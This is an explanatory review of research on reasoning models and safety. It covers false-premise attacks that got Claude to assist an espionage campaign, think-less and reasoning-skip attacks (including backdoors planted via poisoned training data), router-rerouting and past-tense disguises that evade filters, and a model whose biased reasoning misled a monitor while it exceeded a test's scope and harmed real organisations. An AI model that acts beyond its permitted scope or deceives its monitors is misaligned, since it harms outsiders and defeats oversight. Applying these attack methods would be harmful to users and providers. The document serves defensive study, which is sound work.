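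A biased reasoning trace can also mislead a second model that reads it. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors over the Mythos 5 session. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when it could not read the model's reasoning but about 1% when it could, because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was simulated. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

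Both diagnoses are needed. The false statement and the open connection made the harm possible, and an isolated network would have prevented it. But a separate incident weakens the purely operational account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose testers had deliberately turned on internet access. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

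Newer models do better, but the problem remains. In 150 simulated runs modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which was true in these tests. Anthropic found that training on tasks where the right response is to accept failure and stop reduced biased reasoning. The company was investigating its own products, and it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate inquiry.

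Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but a false claim gives no protection and may lead the model to explain away evidence that it is online.

### A false premise supplied on purpose

Attackers had used a false premise against Claude the year before. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.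 It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convincing the model that it was doing defensive testing. Security firms do attack their clients' systems, with permission, and the group relied mostly on the same open-source tools that such firms use. The client's permission makes the difference between a test and a crime, and a model can't tell from a request to scan a network whether the client has given it. The group also split the work into small tasks, so each one revealed little about the purpose.

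Some of the later work didn't fit the claim of defensive testing well. Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which a defensive test rarely requires. A model that had seen the whole operation at once might have doubted the claim. Anthropic's report doesn't describe how the model reasoned about it, so there is no evidence on whether more thinking would have helped. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them.

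False claims of permission also work on a smaller scale. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo et al., 2026) tested agents that book travel and order food. Some agents helped users pay from other people's accounts solely because the users claimed they had the right to.

Asking who gave permission was enough to make Opus 4.7 recognise its mistake, because the model had misled itself and nobody was there to supply an answer. In the espionage campaign, the attackers would probably have answered the same question with another lie.

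### Which false premises can more thinking catch?

More thinking can catch a premise that conflicts with the input, but only if the model spends some of that thinking testing the premise. Zheng and colleagues found that, for user requests and stored memories, the effect of reasoning depended on whether a model used it to scrutinise incoming information or to justify acting on it. The source of a premise also matters. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* that some models may trust text written in the style of their own reasoning as if it were their own conclusion.

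When a premise can be checked, more reasoning helps modestly, and only if the model has the knowledge to check it. Otherwise, the model needs a search tool, or should at least tell the user that it can't confirm the assumption.

A model can't establish by reasoning whether an uncheckable premise is true, but it can work out what would happen if the premise were false and look for a response that is acceptable either way. For the doubled dose, the model could explain how to read the label and ask the carer to confirm the change with the pharmacist before giving any extra tablets. An honest carer would only have to make one phone call. No such response would meet the needs of a security tester who needs an actual attack, so the model can safely help only if something outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or a client's confirmed authorisation, supports the claim.

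## Can an attacker make a model think less?

Most reasoning models read a request before choosing how long to think about it, so whoever writes the request can influence that choice. In the 2025 arithmetic tests, o1-mini and o1-preview resisted attacks once they had thought for long enough, so an attacker who made them stop early could remove much of that protection. Zaremba and colleagues called this a think-less attack and built one to test whether it worked.

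### The think-less experiment

The prompt came from human red-teaming, in which people try to break a model by hand. The researchers built it into a many-shot attack with 64 worked examples, enough to fool the models when they thought only briefly. They compared it with an ordinary many-shot attack on a range of tasks, at several requested levels of reasoning compute.

The think-less version succeeded more often than the ordinary one. It was highly effective against o1-mini, but o1-preview resisted it much better. It also greatly reduced o1-mini's compute and had less effect on o1-preview's, though the researchers show this only in a chart of ratios, without a summary figure. The attack therefore worked better on the model whose thinking it shortened more, as one would expect if shorter thinking was the cause. However, the researchers tested only two models and one prompt, and they acknowledge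 that a different prompt might fool o1-preview too.

The charts plot attack success against the compute that each setting would normally use. A developer who chose a high setting for o1-mini would have expected the protection that comes with it, but the model was thinking far less under attack.

The other attacks might also have worked by shortening the models' thinking. Longer thinking would then still have been a good defence in principle, but developers might not have been able to make a model under attack think longer. Zaremba and colleagues found that in most cases attacks hardly changed how much the models thought, and in some cases the models thought more, for example when the attack was optimised against the model's internals. For these two models at least, shortened thinking is a separate weakness and does not explain why the other attacks worked.

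### Open models that skip thinking altogether

Many open models use special markers to show where reasoning begins and ends. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that if the input makes reasoning look finished before it has begun, the model usually goes straight to its answer. They produced this effect in three ways, each needing a different kind of access, and measured it on mathematics problems.

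| What the attacker must control | Share of problems on which models skipped thinking | Share for one small model after defensive training |
|---|---|---|
| The software that formats each request | 90–100% | 71% |
| Some of the model's training data | 90–100% | 98% |
| Only the text of the request | 73–100% | 77% |

In the first row, changing the formatting software to empty the reasoning stage cut both output length and accuracy on competition problems by about 80%. An ordinary user can't change that software, so the result shows how fragile the reasoning stage is more than it shows a realistic attack.

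The attack in the second row requires tampering with the model's training. The researchers fine-tuned models on 400 examples, 40% of which taught the model to skip thinking whenever a certain phrase appeared. The models still thought normally on at least 96% of problems without the phrase, so an operator who tested such a model on ordinary questions would probably notice nothing. The attack mainly endangers people who use a model that a stranger has modified.

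The attack in the third row needs no change to the model, but the attacker has to search for text that has the effect, using a copy of the model or a closely related model. Text that the researchers developed on ten problems worked on 92–98% of 490 other problems across four DeepSeek models. Text developed on two models in that family worked on other members at least 73% of the time. Zhu and colleagues note that their method depends on knowing the markers a model uses and can't currently be applied to closed models such as o1.

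The defence trained the smallest DeepSeek model on examples that start by skipping the reasoning and then go back and reason in full. Before this training, all three attacks worked every time on the model. The training barely affected the attack that used tampered training, and the other two still worked on about three problems in four. These tests used mathematics problems, so they show that thinking can be switched off in open models but not how much less safe the models become.

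### Models that set their own thinking length

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude bases this decision partly on how complex a request looks, but developers can also influence it with plain-language guidance in the system prompt or the user's message. For instance, a program that uses Claude for a long task might ask for a direct answer in its routine confirmations.

This is a useful feature, but in a chat application the customer writes the user's message and can also ask for less thinking. The effect depends on the effort level. At low and medium effort, the model may skip thinking on simple requests, so an attacker could gain by making a request look simple. At the two highest levels, it always thinks. Claude Fable 5.2 thinks at every level, which should prevent a message from switching its thinking off entirely, though the model still decides how much to think.

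Thinking less does not always make a model less safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared fast and slow thinking in ten models that offer both. On plain harmful requests, slow mode tended to be less safe because the models tended to refuse directly in fast mode. The result reversed when the attacker supplied the opening words of the model's answer. Under that attack, GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful answers on one benchmark 35.2% of the time in fast mode and never in slow mode. Making a model think less therefore seems most useful to an attacker when combined with a trick that careful reasoning would expose, and it may make a plain harmful request less likely to succeed.

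### Services that choose between fast and slow models

Some services use a router, a program that picks a model for each request before any model starts to answer. OpenAI used one when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5 as a network of models, some weaker and cheaper and others stronger and more expensive. In OpenAI's own compliance tests, GPT-5 Thinking followed the Model Spec clearly better than GPT-5 Instant, so a harmful request is more likely to succeed if the router sends it to GPT-5 Instant.

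A typical router estimates the probability that the stronger model would give a better answer, and uses the weaker one when that probability is below a threshold. This is an estimate of difficulty, so a dangerous question that is short and easy can go to the weaker model. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that an attacker got a harmful request past GPT-5's safeguards by adding a few words asking for a quick response, which led the router to choose a less secure model.

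The researchers also measured the problem on four openly available routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, as the weak one. Neither is a reasoning model, so the test shows how easily an attacker can steer a router but not how an attack affects thinking time. On its own, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the 250 harmful prompts they used, and Mixtral to 76%. They set each router to send half of the prompts to each model, then added text to the prompts that they had optimised using the router's own scores.

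| Type of router | Sent to the weak model, before and after the attack | Harmful answers, before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 50% → 96% | 43% → 73% |
| Similarity to past requests | 50% → 73% | 45% → 59% |
| Small trained classifier | 50% → 61% | 45% → 52% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 50% → 48% | 40% → 40% |

The researchers still raised the last router's rate of harmful answers to 51%, using text they wrote without access to that router. In general, though, they found it easier to push requests towards the strong model than towards the weak one, probably because added text makes a request look more complicated.

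Much of the harm in this test came from the routing. Before any attack, the combined system gave harmful answers about four times as often as GPT-4o alone, because half of the harmful prompts went to Mixtral. An attacker may only need to reword and resend a request a few times until one version goes to the weaker model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a detector that compares each new request with known normal ones before the router sees it. It caught all the existing rerouting attacks they tried and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal requests on average. Those attacks put unusual text in front of a question, but a polite request for a quick answer looks much like what honest users write. A detector that flagged such requests would annoy many of those users.

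*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends keeping the user's text away from any router that can relax its own rules. The router would instead use information the application controls, such as the type of task, the customer's account tier and a fixed list of subjects that always go to the safer path. This works well for a company that uses the model for a known task, such as summarising invoices. In a general chatbot, every request has the same declared type, which leaves only the fixed list, and that can't cover every dangerous subject. The paper also warns that if a service retrains its router on past decisions, an attacker who sends enough requests may be able to bias later versions.

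### Why this failure is the easiest to repair

When a think-less attack works, the model usually had everything it needed in its input, including the rule, the request and the attacker's text. The failure is therefore computation-limited, and the developer can restore the lost thinking without learning anything new about the user. In contrast, an unclear policy needs someone to choose between two readings, and a false claim about a doctor's orders needs someone to check with the doctor.

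Restoring the reasoning that an attack cut short only returns the model to the protection it would have had without that attack. If the attacker also reworded the request to fall into a grey area of the policy, the rewording still gives them an advantage.

The best way to restore thinking depends on how the attack shortens it. Suppose a setting normally produces b tokens of thinking and the attack leaves a fraction k of them. The model then thinks for k × b tokens. If k is 0.1, a developer who wants 8,000 tokens under attack would have to choose a setting that normally produces 80,000, and honest users would use ten times as much compute. If the attack makes the model skip thinking entirely, k is 0 and no setting helps. With an enforced minimum of m tokens, the model thinks for

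max(m, k × b)

tokens, which protects it in both cases and adds cost only for requests that would have had less than m.

### An alarm for unusually short thinking

Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect a think-less attack by flagging requests that got unusually little compute. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, makes the same point. The data are easy to get. Anthropic, for example, reports the number of thinking tokens for every request, counting the model's full reasoning even when the customer sees only a summary.

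Honest requests often get little thinking too, so the alarm would raise many false positives. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 contains a think-less attack, the alarm catches 95% of them, and 5% of honest requests get equally little thinking. In a million requests, the alarm would flag 95 attacks and about 50,000 honest requests, so only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Comparing each request with similar ones would help, because little thinking is normal for a greeting but odd for a long contract.

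An alarm this noisy can't justify banning anyone, but it could trigger a second attempt at a higher effort level. A false alarm would use some extra compute and add a short delay. In the example above, the service would repeat about 5% of its requests.

The thinking count can also arrive too late to serve as a warning. When Anthropic's service sends an answer as the model writes it, the count arrives only at the end, after the user has read the answer. A developer who wants to act on the count has to hold the answer back, and users of chat applications notice the wait. In long conversations, repeating a request at a different effort level also forces the service to process the earlier conversation again instead of reusing stored work. In Anthropic's demonstration, changing from high to medium effort meant processing 3,546 tokens a second time.

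### A minimum amount of thinking

A developer who runs an open model can enforce a minimum amount of thinking with budget forcing, which stops the model from ending its thinking early. In Wu and colleagues' results, models forced to think more ignored planted instructions more often but refused plainly harmful requests hardly more often, which suggests that a minimum would help mainly against planted instructions. Customers of closed models have less control. With Anthropic's models, the nearest substitute is an effort level at which the model always thinks.

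A minimum number of thinking tokens adds cost mostly on easy requests. If 80% of requests need 100 thinking tokens and the rest need 3,000, the average is 680. A minimum of 1,000 raises the average to 1,400, which roughly doubles the bill for thinking. A developer could limit the minimum to sensitive settings, such as agents that can send money. Zaremba and colleagues mention being able to raise compute for high-stakes uses as an advantage of using compute as a defense.

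Ri and colleagues' results suggest that guaranteeing a minimum amount of thinking would bring modest gains. They compared openly available models with thinking on and off, and the decision to refuse or comply stayed the same for 70–97% of requests. No model became consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Of the four models they single out, three complied more with thinking on, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, refused more. For such models, a guaranteed minimum would mostly make them more permissive or more cautious.

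Zhu and colleagues made models safer by cutting their reasoning short. They had GPT-4o mini check the reasoning every 200 tokens and stop it when it turned towards something unsafe. The largest DeepSeek model they tested then refused 97% of the harmful questions in StrongREJECT, up from 74%. The gain probably came more from GPT-4o mini's judgment of the danger than from the shorter reasoning. Still, a rule that always forces a model to continue would interfere with this defence.

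Some other defences can make a model think less, which works against setting a minimum thinking length. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) describes an attack that wastes a provider's computation by making a model think for as long as possible. The attack kept DeepSeek's public web model reasoning for more than ten minutes. One remedy the paper suggests is to train models to think less about requests that resemble such attacks, but an attacker might then be able to shorten a model's thinking by imitating them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that models trained to resist prompt attacks wrote much shorter answers to harmless reasoning problems, apparently because the training suppressed complex reasoning in general. A developer who adds either defence should measure thinking length again.

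A minimum also controls only the length of the thinking, so a model can use a thousand tokens working on the task without considering whether it should do it.

### A check that the user's text cannot shorten

A service can also use a separate program to decide whether a request or an answer is acceptable. A user can then make the main model think less without shortening the check. This still lets honest users choose a quick answer, which a required minimum amount of reasoning would not.

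The check has to read the user's text, so a second reasoning model that sets its own thinking length would have the same weakness as the first. A simple classifier avoids this because it reads the input once and returns a score, so the compute it uses depends only on the length of the text. But it can't reason, so it may miss harm that takes more work to find, and it is difficult to train well. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* explains that a defence trained only on examples labelled benign or malicious can do well by learning which words appear and where. It then rejects harmless requests that look like attacks, and it may let through an attacker who avoids the usual words.

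A reasoning model with an enforced minimum amount of thinking would make a stronger check, but it would add a second round of thinking to every request. A service could save money by using it only when the classifier is unsure or the main model's thinking was unusually short. The second model should judge the request and the answer without relying on the first model's reasoning, since in the Mythos 5 incident that reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor into finding nothing wrong.

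The best available evidence that safeguards outside the model's own thinking can protect it comes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reported results for prompt injection against a web-browsing agent, taken from the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2026. With thinking on and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic's safeguards cut that to 0.5%. With thinking turned off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. The difference between 0.5% and zero is too small to show that thinking did harm, but an attacker who switched off the model's thinking in that test would have gained nothing.

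## Does a longer reasoning trace mean more thought about safety?

A reasoning model can think about a request for a long time but spend very little of that time on whether it should help. It might write three thousand tokens on how to carry out a plan well and one sentence noting that the plan could be dangerous. All of these tokens count toward the thinking budget, but only those relevant to whether it should help can protect the model.

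Let c be the total amount of thinking, and let σ be the share that goes to the safety decision. The amount the model spends on that decision is

s = σ × c

The earlier formula for the attack success rate included e(c), the model's error rate on requests that the policy settles. That error rate more plausibly depends on s than on c. If so, doubling the thinking budget c helps only if σ falls by less than half. If σ halves, s stays the same and so does the error rate.

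### A decision visible before the thinking

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues at Princeton measured how early four open models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, settle on refusing or complying. The models answered 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them written as jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that look suspicious. Four classifiers voted on whether each final answer was a refusal. The prompts were hard enough that Qwen3-8B helped with 86.9% of the harmful ones and GPT-OSS-20B refused 44.9% of the harmless ones.

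At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it picks the next token. The researchers trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, on the hidden state at the first thinking token to score how likely the final answer was to be a refusal.

They judged the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random request the model ended up refusing than to a random one it ended up answering. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

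The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95 across the four models. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76–88% of the time, with refusals and compliances weighted equally. A second probe, trained only on the first word the model wrote, did little better than chance. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

An early decision can be a good one. Many requests are easy, and Ri and colleagues accept that a model may get those right immediately. The early signal is worrying only if later thinking rarely corrects a wrong start.

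### What later thinking changed

The researchers generated eight reasoning traces for each prompt and cut each trace off after a fifth of its length, two fifths, and so on. They had the model write eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement among those answers as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that were refusals. This is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the trace, about the value when 19 answers in 20 agree, and it fell further with later cuts.

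Answers from the same cut can agree with each other but differ from the answer the model would have reached by thinking to the end. The researchers therefore also varied the amount of thinking directly, collecting 32 answers to each prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. As mentioned earlier, 70–97% of decisions stayed the same in this comparison.

When thinking changed a model's decision, better handling of harmless prompts came with worse handling of harmful ones, or the reverse. The three models that complied more when thinking was on tended to do so for both kinds of prompt, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

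Forcing the models to continue past their natural stopping point changed little. Wu and colleagues had extended thinking in much the same way and also found that refusal rates on harmful requests stayed flat. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes some errors more than others, reports a similar tradeoff in four models. Thinking made them more accurate on questions they should answer, but also made them answer more of the questions they should have refused.

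Reasoning traces often read as if the model were weighing whether to refuse or comply. Ri and colleagues had three language models label each sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as leaning towards refusal, compliance, or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers then generated 100 final answers from the text just before each switch and 100 from the text just after it.

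In 71–92% of swings, the share of refusals did not change significantly. About three quarters of swings came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. When a swing changed the answers, it moved them in the direction of the text 87–98% of the time. These models can therefore reconsider a request by thinking about it, but a swing significantly changed the answers only about once in every five to eleven traces.

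### Can the first words settle the outcome?

A probe that predicts a refusal doesn't show what caused it. Other researchers have changed the start of the trace and measured what followed.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied small models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. Forcing the first word of the trace to be "Safety" reduced the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another. Phrases of up to eight tokens were not reliably better than the single word.

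The forced word was the same for every request, so it gave the models no information about any particular one. Evidently, the models could already recognise many of these requests as harmful but had not acted on that recognition. But some of the gain may come from a general tendency to refuse. A version that trained one artificial token for the same position cut harmful answers to 2.2% and 4.8%, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the first model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the second.

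That version also worked less well against jailbreaks, which still succeeded about a quarter of the time on one benchmark. Yang and colleagues think jailbreaks often change the model's internal assessment of whether the request is harmful before the thinking starts, in which case a nudge at the start of the thinking would come too late.

The rest of the trace can matter too. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and up to five answers from each trace. For many prompts, answers from the same trace agreed much more than answers from different traces, so the text of the trace affected the answer.

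They then looked at the 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended most on the trace. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters often settled whether it would refuse or comply in the first sentence of its trace. For one prompt about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 trials when the trace opened by noting that someone was asking for this. It almost always complied after an almost identical opening that treated the topic as its own question.

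GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes became settled more gradually. This may be because OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies, whereas the DeepSeek model was trained by imitation and has no documented safety training of its own, though the models also differ in size.

This doesn't contradict the Princeton results, which average over all prompts, including the many on which a model does the same thing every time, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which its behavior varied.

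Evidence from outside safety suggests that an early signal of a model's decision can also help cause that decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a model's hidden states to predict, before it began thinking, whether it would use a tool such as a search function. When they shifted the hidden states towards the opposite choice, the model switched in up to 79% of cases, and its trace often contained arguments for the new choice. Shifting them in an unrelated direction changed nothing.

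However, early commitment may depend on training. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that reasons before deciding whether to intervene. Before the reasoning, its hidden states predicted the decision barely better than the input text did. The decision became readable from the hidden states only near the end of the reasoning.

### The share of the trace that concerns safety

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured σ directly in *RAPO*. They gave harmful requests to Qwen3-1.7B, split its reasoning traces into sentences, and counted the tokens in sentences about safety. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, with and without jailbreak techniques, and from StrataSword, which has three levels of increasingly complex jailbreaks.

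| Requests | Average thinking tokens | Safety share when the attack succeeded | Safety share when the model refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 17.6% | 36.8% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, with attacks | 743 | 15.7% | 27.9% | 50% |
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 27.2% | 55.1% | 9% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 18.7% | 41.9% | 36% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 6.4% | 24.8% | 58% |

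In every row, the safety share was smaller when the attack succeeded. The model thought almost three times as long at level 3 as at level 1, yet it was much easier to attack at level 3. If successful and refused traces were about equally long, the model used roughly 195 tokens on safety at level 1, 240 at level 2 and 155 at level 3, so nearly all of the added thinking was about something other than safety.

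The researchers support this with a theorem about a simplified model in which a request mixes one harmful idea with k harmless ones. In this model, the number of safety steps needed for a refusal grows at least in proportion to k. An attacker who adds harmless material to a request would then force the model to think more about safety to stay as safe as before. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) similarly reports that long harmless reasoning can weaken a model's internal refusal signal.

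The table can't show whether the safety reasoning or the decision came first. A model that has already decided to refuse has little to write about except its reasons, which raises the safety share, while one that has decided to help fills the trace with the task. If the decision usually comes early, as the Princeton probe suggests, the safety share may be largely a result of it. The data also come from a single, very small model.

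A model may also recognise a request as unsafe and still answer it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) looked for signs of concern inside a model while it was still reading medical requests. The signs appeared for 11 of the 14 harmful requests the model refused, all six harmful requests it answered, and none of the 20 harmless ones. The sample is tiny, so this evidence is only suggestive.

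### Training a model to think more about safety

Wei and colleagues built a training method on their finding. In the first stage, the model learns to open each trace with a paragraph about safety, longer for complicated requests than for simple ones. It practises on 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts. In the second stage, it earns a reward made of two parts:

reward = R + G

R scores the safety paragraph. It is 1 if the depth of the paragraph suits the complexity of the request, 0 if the paragraph is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it isn't about safety. G is 1 if the final answer refuses a harmful request or replies usefully to a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

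On WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate fell from 62.3% to 7.4% for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and from 70.9% to 15.8% for Qwen3-1.7B. The 8-billion-parameter model also refused more harmless prompts, 9.6% compared with 0.8%.

A breakdown for Qwen3-1.7B suggests what caused the gain. The first stage alone brought the rate down to 36.1%. Adding only the reward for safety reasoning lowered it to 34.4%, adding only the reward for right answers lowered it to 22.3%, and adding both lowered it to 15.8%. Rewarding deeper safety reasoning seems to have helped, but mainly when the model also learned which answer the reasoning should lead to.

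Ri and colleagues tried the same method on their four models, with harder harmless prompts. The last column of the table shows d′, a measure of how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, calculated from their figures with the earlier formula.

| Model | Helped with harmful prompts, before and after | Refused harmless prompts, before and after | d′, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
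| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 34.7% | 6.0% → 35.0% | 0.43 → 0.78 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 0.26 → 0.93 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 55.4% | 38.5% → 53.4% | 0.36 → −0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 44.0% | 44.9% → 67.5% | 0.76 → −0.30 |

Over-refusal rose on all four models. None of the nine defences that the Princeton group tested lowered both kinds of error on any model, and the group concludes that such defences mostly trade one kind of error for the other. That conclusion seems to slightly understate what this method did for the first two models. Most of the change was a greater willingness to refuse, but d′ also rose, so those models got better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

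The method failed badly on the other two models, which ended up refusing harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. The researchers had to adapt the method to the different format of those models' traces, which may have contributed to the failure.

In Olmo-3-7B-Think, three methods that insert safety reminders into the trace without any training cut the rate of harmful help from 70.6% to between 31% and 38%, but roughly doubled refusals of harmless prompts. Swings in the reasoning that changed the answer also became rarer, so the reminders seem to have pushed the model toward refusing without making it deliberate more.

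### When the longest traces do worst

An unusually long reasoning trace can be a sign that an attack is working. Zaremba and colleagues compared attacks at the same requested level of reasoning compute. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in cases with a median amount of thinking. The researchers call this "nerd sniping", a joking term for distracting a clever person with an absorbing puzzle. In the longest traces, the model appeared to be stuck in unproductive loops.

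This is compatible with their main finding that more thinking makes models harder to attack. Students who spend the longest on an exam question are often stuck, but giving the whole class more time still raises the average mark. Similarly, a higher setting gave the models more time to think on every request, while the 5% comparison selected the requests they struggled with. The researchers didn't assign the extra thinking in those cases, so the comparison can't show that the length itself did harm.

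Attackers may still be able to exploit the pattern. In some cases the study's automated attacker found what the researchers call a distraction attack, which keeps the model busy with something unrelated to the policy and can make it use an abnormally large amount of compute. Unlike a think-less attack, which lowers c, a distraction attack lowers σ and may raise c, so a required minimum amount of thinking would not stop it and an alarm for unusually short traces would not detect it.

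### Do larger models waste as much?

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters. Ri and colleagues found the same early signal in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but they acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently.

A few results from proprietary models are more encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.45% of policy-breaking requests by default and to 99.06% with extended thinking. Harmful responses therefore fell from 1.55% to 0.94%, or by about two fifths. However, the margins of error overlap, and these figures don't show whether the model also refused more harmless requests. OpenAI's early reasoning models also resisted known jailbreaks better with more thinking, so at least some of their extra compute helped.

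None of these tests shows when a large proprietary model makes its decision or how much of its trace concerns safety. Outside researchers usually can't check, because companies hide the traces and the hidden states.

### What a flat curve can conceal

A flat curve does not prove that information was missing, because the model may have spent the extra compute on something else.

Suppose a model's error rate on harmful requests starts at 40% and halves with every 200 tokens it uses on the safety decision. One model always devotes a fifth of its thinking to safety. When its budget grows from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, its safety thinking grows from 200 to 800 tokens, and its error rate falls from 20% to 2.5%. A second model uses 200 tokens on safety whatever its budget, so its error rate stays at 20%. Both models have the same information, but an experimenter who saw only the second model's results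 might wrongly conclude that no amount of thinking could help.

Wasted compute may therefore explain some of the flat curves that Wu and colleagues found in open models, though it fits the rewording attacks on OpenAI's models less well.

An experimenter can test whether a model wastes reasoning by keeping the request and the budget fixed and changing only what the model thinks about. The one-line instruction that made o4-mini far better at spotting flawed mathematics problems worked this way. It contained no facts about any particular problem, so missing information can't explain the low detection rate without it.

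A safety version would add the same instruction to every request, asking the model to work out who could be harmed and which rule applies before it starts on the task. The experimenter would run harmful and harmless prompts at several reasoning budgets, with and without the instruction, and compare d′. If d′ rose with the budget only when the instruction was present, the original model had not been using the extra compute effectively to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

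Counting safety tokens would help, but even that count, s, overstates the useful thinking, because most swings in the Princeton traces had no measurable effect on the answer. If d′ also stayed flat with the instruction, and changing the first words of the trace made no difference, an unsettled policy or a missing fact would be the more likely explanation.

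## What if honest and malicious users would send the same words?

A landlord whose tenant has lost the key and a burglar planning a break-in can both ask a model how a common type of door lock fails. Suppose the developer has a clear policy that the model should help people who have a right to open the door and refuse everyone else. The model can't reliably apply this policy, even with its whole thinking budget, because nothing in the message establishes whether the sender has that right.

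Bayes' rule shows how much the words can contribute:

odds that the sender is malicious, after reading = odds before reading × P(words | malicious) / P(words | honest)

If malicious and honest people are equally likely to write these words, the fraction is 1, and reading the message doesn't change the odds that the sender is malicious. Longer thinking can help a model estimate the fraction, but it can't change the true value.

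In many real requests, the fraction isn't 1. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask about locks is a burglar, and burglars are 20 times as likely as landlords to ask for a method that leaves no marks. Asking for such a method raises the probability that someone is a burglar from 0.1% to about 2%. But a burglar who expects this will ask the landlord's question instead. In practice, it matters how often a capable model fails to detect a harmful purpose behind ordinary wording.

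### Screening requests by reading them

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) presented each of 100 harmful requests in eight ways known from earlier work on jailbreaks. For each of 11 models, including GPT-5 and o3, they used a second copy as a filter, which rated the sender's motivation from the request on a scale from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless). Requests that scored 2 or more went to the first copy.

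The filter worked well on requests in their original wording, letting through an average of 1.5% of the harmful ones and 93% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its results on the disguised requests depended heavily on the disguise.

| How the attacker presented the request | Attack success rate without the filter | Requests the filter let through | Attack success rate with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
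| Inside computer code | 61% | 2% | 2% |
| With the text reversed | 48% | 2% | 1% |
| As background for a novel | 54% | 50% | 35% |
| As a question about the past | 57% | 75% | 43% |

The first two disguises worked on many of the models when the task was to answer the request. When a copy of the same model only had to judge the request, it nearly always detected them, because they look odd, while the past-tense questions look like ordinary curiosity.

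The contrast was sharpest for OpenAI's three reasoning models. As filters, GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini let through at most 8% of the requests that came with a cover story about a novel or about safety training, but 73%, 86% and 49%, respectively, of the past-tense questions. A careful reader has reason to doubt a cover story, but students and journalists routinely ask historical questions.

A stricter filter would probably not have solved the problem. Accepting only requests that scored 4 would have rejected 37% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, and it would still have let some disguised requests through. For example, GPT-5 gave a 4 to a past-tense question about extortion, on the grounds that it suggested an academic interest.

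The attack success rates depend on GPT-4's judgment. It marked an answer as unsafe if someone could plausibly misuse the information in it, so some of the successes are probably answers that a developer would allow. The filter's pass rates don't depend on that judgment, but they include every past-tense question as an attack because the researchers derived it from a harmful request. A historian could send many of the same questions, and a filter would be right to pass them.

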